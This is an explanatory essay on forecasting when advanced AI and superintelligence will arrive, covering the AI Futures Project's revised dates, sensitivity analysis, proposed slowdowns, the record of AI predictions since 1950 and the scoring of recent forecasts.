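These calculations assume that the model is right. To allow for error, a forecaster can estimate how likely that is and choose a probability to use if the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives superintelligence a 70% chance by 2036. A forecaster thinks the model is 75% likely to be right, and would otherwise use the 12% that Laplace's rule gives for the next ten years. The combined chance is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 12%, or about 56%. If the forecaster thought the model was only 50% likely to be right, the combined chance would be 41%. At 75%, it would be at most 78%, even if the model gave superintelligence a 100% chance by 2036.

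A forecaster should trust a model less after a result to which it gave a low probability. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied in November. Suppose a rival model had given it 20%. A forecaster who had put 75% weight on the project's model and 25% on the rival should now put only about 38% on the project's model, because 0.75 × 4% is 3%, 0.25 × 20% is 5%, and 3 is about 38% of 8. The drop should be smaller if METR's estimate may be wrong.

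Forecasters usually make this adjustment by judgement. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, which was later than his model's date and included such an adjustment. He made another for the rebuilt model in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

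With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A forecaster would get the same results by giving the model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to a forecast with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

Both men moved AC later, which makes sense if the most likely mistake is overlooking an obstacle. But the surprise in November went the other way, with AI apparently speeding up research more than the model had predicted. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore widen the range at both ends. Lifland has sometimes chosen earlier dates than the model's. In January 2026 his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

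### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time and recording how far the date moves. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that one input to the AI Futures Model, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this input well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

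Kwa built a smaller model with 8 inputs instead of 33, and without time horizons. Its median date for AI that can do 99% of AI research and development is 2032. He then varied each input while the others ranged over their plausible values, and found that two mattered most:

- **How quickly ideas get harder to find.** This is β in the growth model. A value of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, delays the date to 2034.
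- **How much AI has to improve to take over more of the work.** In Kwa's range, software has to become between 4.5 and 67 times as efficient for AI to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 73%. This input delays the date beyond 2036 on its own only if the factor is more than about 37.

The weight given to labour relative to computation had little effect on the date, since both grow quickly in the model. In Cotra's calculation of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers, the same weight changed the answer severalfold. An input that barely affects the date can therefore still be crucial for interpreting the evidence.

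Sensitivity analysis cannot test assumptions that the modeller holds fixed. Kwa assumed that computing power would grow 2.6 times a year until 2029, so none of his runs shows what would happen if investment collapsed in 2027. He thinks every sensible model will put the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2036, provided that progress does not stall and nobody deliberately slows it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about those two conditions. Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours and describes its inputs as educated guesses.

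The forecaster should report more than the median, because some changes affect only the later dates. In the two-stage example, lengthening the slow route to AC from five years to eight leaves the median at the end of 2031 but moves the date by which superintelligence is at least 75% likely from the end of 2034 to the end of 2037.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the authors kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, with about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast.

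The table tracks the two forecasters with the longest public records. The dates are medians unless marked otherwise, and rows with different milestones are not directly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (mode 2027) | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Rebuilt model, slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
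| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Same rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecasts moved later gradually during 2025. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July, after he corrected errors in the model and METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the rebuilt model. That model, published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

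In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast for AC earlier by one to two years, and their forecast for TED-AI earlier by about 1.5 years. They relied mainly on METR's measurements, but also gave some weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies had repeated their predictions of early automation instead of backing down. The August revision, which added the uplift and revenue methods, was small.

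In August, the group also made its forecasts conditional on companies developing AI as fast as was technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for political delays, though some of the authors had assumed there would be none. Removing an allowance for delay makes the forecast date earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

In February, a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of *AI 2027* asked whether a big swing in the forecasts would be visible well in advance or could happen with little warning. The November revision happened with little warning. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, all the update's authors expected it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by an amount that *AI 2027* had forecast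 for five months later. This was evidence against the assumption that had led to later dates in December 2025.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors of *AI 2027* had delayed their forecast. They were right about the direction, but the AI Futures Project listed three errors in the reports:

- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident of a milestone arriving in 2027.
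- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's result for median inputs. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the default settings were Lifland's and gave later dates.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing his old mode with his new median gives a shift of about three and a half years. The group accepted part of the blame, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one author wrote that they had contacted every outlet. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

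### Honest updating or a receding date

Kokotajlo has moved his median date for AGI both earlier and later. In 2018 it was roughly 2070, but by the end of 2022 it was only about four and a half years away. In January 2026 it was still almost five years away, so that period on its own looks like a date that keeps receding. He then moved it earlier again in 2026. Someone who was only protecting a prediction from failure would have had no reason to move it earlier.

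A median is also a poor test of a forecaster's consistency, since it drifts later whenever time passes without the event. The probability of the event by a fixed date is better, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect it to move in a particular direction. Suppose the chance by 2030 is 60% today, and next year's evidence is equally likely to raise or lower it. If the chance would rise to 75% in the first case, it has to fall to 45% in the second. A forecaster who already expects it to fall should lower it now.

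This is the basis of two complaints about the November revisions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that many people were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". One test is whether the same people would have kept their dates if METR had found no acceleration at Anthropic. If so, they gave the report too much weight when it did find acceleration.

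That question is easier to answer if the forecaster named the evidence beforehand. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited his earlier arguments for very fast progress that year. He wrote that if they had been right, AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* likewise set a deadline for Anthropic's claim, which it expected to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also described the less capable but still impressive systems it did expect by early 2027, including AI that usually succeeds at a full day's work for a research engineer. Readers can therefore check whether progress is ahead of this forecast, as well as whether it is behind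 Anthropic's.

The AI Futures Project's revisions do reasonably well on this test. The group had used METR's time horizons in its model before April, so faster growth in them was bound to bring its dates forward. It had also told a reader that another year of data would probably make it a little more confident if the dates stayed the same or moved earlier, but might make it less confident if they moved later, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. The November surprise was measurable because the published model already gave a probability for each speed-up.

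In April, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon that AC requires because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That decision is harder to defend, because nobody could have checked beforehand what would count as impressive. He may well have been right, but a forecaster who can lower the requirement after seeing a good model can also raise it after a disappointing one, and the date would then depend on the forecaster's mood.

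### Adding deliberate slowdowns

A slowdown postpones superintelligence only by as much as it delays the work leading to it, which may be far less than the length of the slowdown. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic did not stop its other research, which can still improve the methods that the delayed model will use. Lifland thinks the forecasting model behind this estimate understates the delay, but only slightly.

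Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one, and said Anthropic would try 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence with the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland had used for the earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
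|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next because each new AI model must wait before it can help build its successor. The growth is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them throughout the transition. All of the estimates also rely on the same forecasting model, which did not predict what METR reported in November.

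A forecast should add any slowdown as another duration. Delays of days or weeks are negligible when the range of error covers years, but a long pause is not. If governments have a one in four chance of imposing a two-year pause in the two-stage example, the chance of superintelligence within three years falls from 38.5% to 29%. The chance within five years falls from 56% to 52%, so the median stays at the end of 2031. This assumes that a pause is equally likely however fast AI improves. If rapid progress alarms governments into imposing one, the pause will mostly delay the earliest dates.

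## How the dates predicted between 1950 and 2012 turned out

The AI Futures Project has been publishing and revising its dates for less than two years, but older predictions give a much longer record. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, including philosophical arguments that computers can't think. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

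### Turning each prediction into a year

Very few of the forecasters had named a year and given it a 50% chance. To compare them, Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction summarised the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
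- If the forecaster dated only a less capable AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because the database had about as many of one as of the other.

A phrase such as "within thirty years" can mean a range or a final date, so Armstrong read extracts from the originals and decided case by case. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but taking the midpoint of the second puts their dates 50 years apart. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the database, instead records the first year in which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. It also leaves out duplicates, large surveys and some repeated predictions by the same person. The median date of the remaining 65 entries was 2030 by Armstrong's rules and 2037 by AI Impacts' method.

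The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years. The database included Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of 2207, which he disowned in *AI timeline prediction data*. Still, 34 of the 95 dates (36%) were 16 to 25 years away when the forecaster gave them. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will retire before it can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer this range.

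By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. The median predicted date is 2030, so at least half are still open in December 2026. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the median will have been almost exactly right, although Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, thought the predictions looked little better than random guesses. Some of that accuracy would be luck, because the median depends on how many predictions Wang and Potter happened to find from each decade.

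### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert at predicting when AI would arrive, and repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

The finding came from a misread spreadsheet, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The database recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Exactly 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who relied on experts. An AI researcher who backed a date with a model was therefore counted as a non-expert.

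Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. The journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accept that they made the mistake. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so the error may not have changed the percentages much, but the comparison is no longer reliable evidence about expertise. It does suggest that people predict similar dates whether or not they give reasons.

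### Differences between groups and decades

For the correction, Armstrong compared four groups of forecasters. The last column adds AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
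| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, and most of the predictions clustered around twenty years come from AGI researchers and futurists. But the medians are based on few predictions, with six each for futurists and others, and 13 and 16 for the two groups of researchers.

AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more about AGI. But AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that people who think AGI is near are also more likely to choose AGI research as a career. We can't use the database to tell these explanations apart until human-level AI arrives and we know which group's dates were closer.

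Differences between decades are smaller. The median prediction in the whole database put AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, this would happen only 1.6% of the time (0.5<sup>6</sup>). But predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far away. Forecasters who always put AI the same number of years away may be ignoring new evidence, but Laplace's rule also moves the date later as years pass without AI, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

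### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

Kevin Kelly suspected that forecasters choose dates they might live to see, an idea he got from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

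Kelly named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and tested it on his blog, The Technium, with his own chart of predictions. In half the cases, a forecaster who lived to 100 would see the Singularity they predicted. This result is much weaker than Maes's. A 45-year-old who lives to 100 has 55 years left, and most forecasters of any age predicted AI sooner than that.

The chart also misquotes people. Besides the misleading dates for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, it gives 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said that AI might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years. Critics complained that Kelly left out Alan Turing, Good and several well-known people who expected superintelligence long after their own deaths.

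If Maes's pattern were general, older forecasters would expect AI sooner. Someone who expected to live to 80 would put AI about 50 years away at age 30 and about 20 years away at 60. In AI Impacts' version of the database, the correlation between age and years to AI is −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) gives the figure as 6 out of 37 when each person's predictions are limited to one. One of those 37 predictions put AI 184 years after the forecaster's expected death, and two put it 41 years before.

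Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that wishful thinking would affect predictions of mind copying more than predictions of human-level AI, because copying a mind might save the forecaster's life, while human-level AI would not necessarily do so.

### Simon, Minsky and the early hype

The best-known failed predictions come from two founders of AI research, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics considered beautiful. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial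 intelligence.

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser tracked down many of these predictions for Open Philanthropy and read them in context. He found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's 1960 prediction, for instance, comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts he meant human-level AI.

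This defence only partly works. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Simon said that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980, and they were not.

Muehlhauser has much stronger doubts about the most extreme prediction. In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon alone for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

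Minsky later recalled that he had agreed at the time with another founder, John McCarthy, who thought AI would take between four and four hundred years. He may have remembered his view as more cautious than it was, since the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count against him, but he did make the 1967 prediction, and it failed.

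Muehlhauser also found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. Its collapse disappointed investors, but it doesn't count as another failed prediction of human-level AI.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

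Simon and Minsky were not typical. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They were asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence.

| Answer | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Wrong since 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong since 2022 |
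| More than 50 years | 42% | Right |

In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) observed that almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been wrong. That changed in 2022, when the 50-year predictions ran out. The largest group had predicted that human-level AI would take more than 50 years, and they were right, although nobody has built it yet. But their prediction ruled out very little, because it would have been right whether AI arrived in 2023 or in 3023.

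The poll also seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who expected AI in 35 would have had to choose 20 or 50. Michie said little about how the poll worked, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Even so, the poll covers about ten times as many people as the six public predictions from before 1980, and nearly three-quarters of its respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala's database included the whole poll as a single prediction.

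### Which predictions survive in the record

Public predictions overrepresent people who expect AI soon, because someone who thinks it is centuries away has less reason to write about it. AI Impacts made seven comparisons between surveys and public statements by similar groups. The survey median was 7 to 23 years later in three, two years earlier in one, and within the range of the public statements in the other three.

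The 95 dated predictions also leave out early sceptics, many of whom thought AI was impossible and so had no date to give. Armstrong found that before the 1990s, nobody in the database gave a date more than fifty years away. Later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two".

Writers repeat the boldest predictions and forget more cautious ones. Simon's twenty-year prediction is famous, but Muehlhauser also quotes a more cautious one by the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1960, Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership until machines could think alone, and wrote that this period might last 10 years or 500.

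The predictions are not independent either. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of those in the database came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* takes its forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which kept Luu from choosing only the failures. However, some of these futurists may be well known because they made bold predictions.

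Failed predictions are also disproportionately short-range, because a prediction can't fail until its date has passed. Suppose that every year from 1981 to 2010 one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, 20 of the ten-year predictions and 10 of the twenty-year predictions have failed, but none of the thirty-year ones have. Ten-year predictions make up two-thirds of the failures but only a third of all predictions.

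Armstrong and Sotala overlooked this effect when they compared the 15 failed predictions with the rest. They found the two sets similar and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* replies that if forecasters never change, failed predictions ought to forecast shorter waits than the whole set does, so if the two sets look the same, recent forecasters must be behaving differently from earlier ones. Yet its own comparison of predictions before and after 2000 found little difference, and 15 failures are too few to settle the question.

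### When expert judgement is reliable

Research on expertise gives a better reason to distrust these dates than the faulty comparison did. Armstrong and Sotala drew on work by the psychologist James Shanteau and others, who found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when they get fast feedback, face similar cases again and again, and can divide the problem into parts. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of forecasts a year. Someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait thirty years to learn whether that one forecast was right.

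Human-level AI can arrive only once, but forecasters can break the problem into parts and make shorter-term predictions along the way. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many had done neither. They also recommend asking experts to build a simple model and then using its prediction, because simple models often predict better than the experts who designed them.

Dividing the problem helps only if people can estimate the parts. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress through work and money, from insight, which requires a new idea. Project managers can often estimate grind quite well if they are not working on the project themselves. As an example of insight, Armstrong and Sotala take the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and ask how anyone could estimate when mathematicians will prove it. They infer from its age that a proof is probably not imminent.

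Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. In 2012, Laplace's rule would have given about an 8% chance (14/168) of a proof within those 14 years. The example supports the paper's claim that it is hard to predict when an insight will come, but it also shows that a new tool can suddenly make past failures a poor guide.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions, the earliest of which shows how hard it is to recognise a good forecaster in advance. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organisers were the leading experts of their day, had built or programmed computers, and divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong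 and colleagues conclude that their prediction would have seemed the most reliable one available, yet it was wildly wrong. Machines did not use language fluently until more than sixty years later.

The organisers had received fast feedback in their earlier work, but on different tasks from the ones they were forecasting. Computers were already good at calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet knew that tasks people find easy can be the hardest for a machine. Understanding ordinary English therefore seemed unlikely to be harder than those calculations.

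Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, did better. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he described a pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too. He correctly identified ambiguity in language as a major obstacle. But he was wrong to suggest that digital computers might be close to their limits and that no one could work directly towards building intelligent ones. Armstrong and colleagues think computer scientists should have taken Dreyfus more seriously, but admit that those scientists had little reason to at the time and that most outsiders' predictions fail.

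Kurzweil is the only one of the five with enough dated predictions to grade. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split this into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
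| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Kurzweil was right or nearly right 42% of the time, or 48% excluding the statements that the volunteers could not classify. One volunteer made almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group of volunteers, who worked without randomisation, was harsher and judged 57% of the statements false or weakly false.

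Whether 42% is a good score depends on how surprising the predictions were in 1999, which is difficult to judge afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues found many of them quite specific and were impressed. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's assessments of himself, in which he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). They concluded that his extrapolation of computing trends deserved more trust than his personal judgement, since a forecaster who counts most misses as hits learns little from them. His grades are also only indirect evidence about his 2029 date for human-level AI, because they come from predictions about many separate technologies ten years ahead.

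## How recent forecasts have scored, and where the main ones now stand

Most predictions made before 2012 came without probabilities, so Armstrong could compare little more than their dates. Recent forecasters often attach probabilities to events that could happen within a few years, so researchers can grade those forecasts with a scoring rule.

### Two scoring rules

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, so the scores below count the event as having happened.

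The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Todd's score is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86.

The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 for a probability of 50% and rises by 1 each time the probability halves. Todd's penalty is 3.8.

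| Forecaster | Chance by the end of 2027 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Median expert on LEAP | 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | About 7% | 0.87 | 3.9 |

The last row converts a survey's median date into a three-year probability. More than a thousand AI researchers answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and their median date for such a result was about 2054, thirty years away. If the chance is the same every year, that implies a 6.7% chance within three years (1 − 0.5<sup>3/30</sup>). LEAP's experts had an easier question, because an AI that substantially helped people solve the problem would also count. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, so the panel expected it eventually but was very wrong about when.

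Both rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, saying 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while saying either 10% or 50% gives 0.25. The rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme forecasts. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 0.01% both get a Brier score of about 1, but their log penalties are 6.6 and 13.3. The log score therefore better distinguishes people who thought something unlikely from people who had nearly ruled it out.

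A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting. If a forecaster gives 7% to each of a hundred unrelated events and seven happen, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, even though those seven each score 0.86. Todd's other large misses also underestimated the pace of progress, which is better evidence of bias than one miss, though several of them concerned the same burst of progress in mathematics and coding.

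### AI researchers: a good survey and a bad one

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander graded the answers in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, which is what an unbiased forecaster should expect. Only Angry Birds had taken longer than the date by which the researchers gave AI a 90% chance of success. They had predicted 2023 for the history essay, which Alexander judged exactly right.

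AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the researchers did badly. By June 2023 nine milestones had come earlier than the median date and none later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. The researchers also gave future dates for some achievements that had already happened. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but their median date for it was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to the judges, met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

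Alexander suspects that researchers in both years were really judging how hard each task sounded. They gave easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. In 2016 those answers happened to fit what followed. By 2022 the medium tasks were months away, but the typical forecast date was three years later than it had been in 2016. It would have moved six years later if forecasters had ignored all progress, and not at all if their first forecasts had been on track.

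The 2016 survey also looks worse now than it did in 2023, because more of its difficult questions have been settled. Its median forecast was that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. The 2022 respondents brought this forward to 2037, one of their few large moves in the right direction. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so the two medians were about forty and eleven years too late. Alexander could not have counted this error in his grades, because AI had not yet reached the milestone when he assigned them.

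### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters have better records than most people on questions about politics and economics, but this advantage has not carried over reliably to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. They were asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. An AI from Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

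The institute later reported how likely the participants had thought this was to happen by 2025. The table also includes Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had made a bet on nearly the same question.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or less | 2.6 or less |
| Experts in AI | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
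| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |

All of them thought the event unlikely. The log score shows more clearly that the superforecasters had come closest to ruling it out.

LEAP, the institute's current panel, lets us compare forecasts on newer questions. Todd joined in August 2025 and made forecasts that he calls formal but rushed. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

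| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most others lower | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
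| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

Todd explains two of his mistakes. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. A score that rises from 5% to 10% in six months will reach 20% a year later if it keeps gaining five points every six months, but 40% if it keeps doubling. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he found his later forecasts more accurate.

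The time-horizon forecasts went out of date fastest. LEAP's members answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the record was 1.5 hours when they began. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about five and a half months if the horizon doubles every four months and under ten if it doubles every seven. Even at the slower pace, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, before all three median forecasts.

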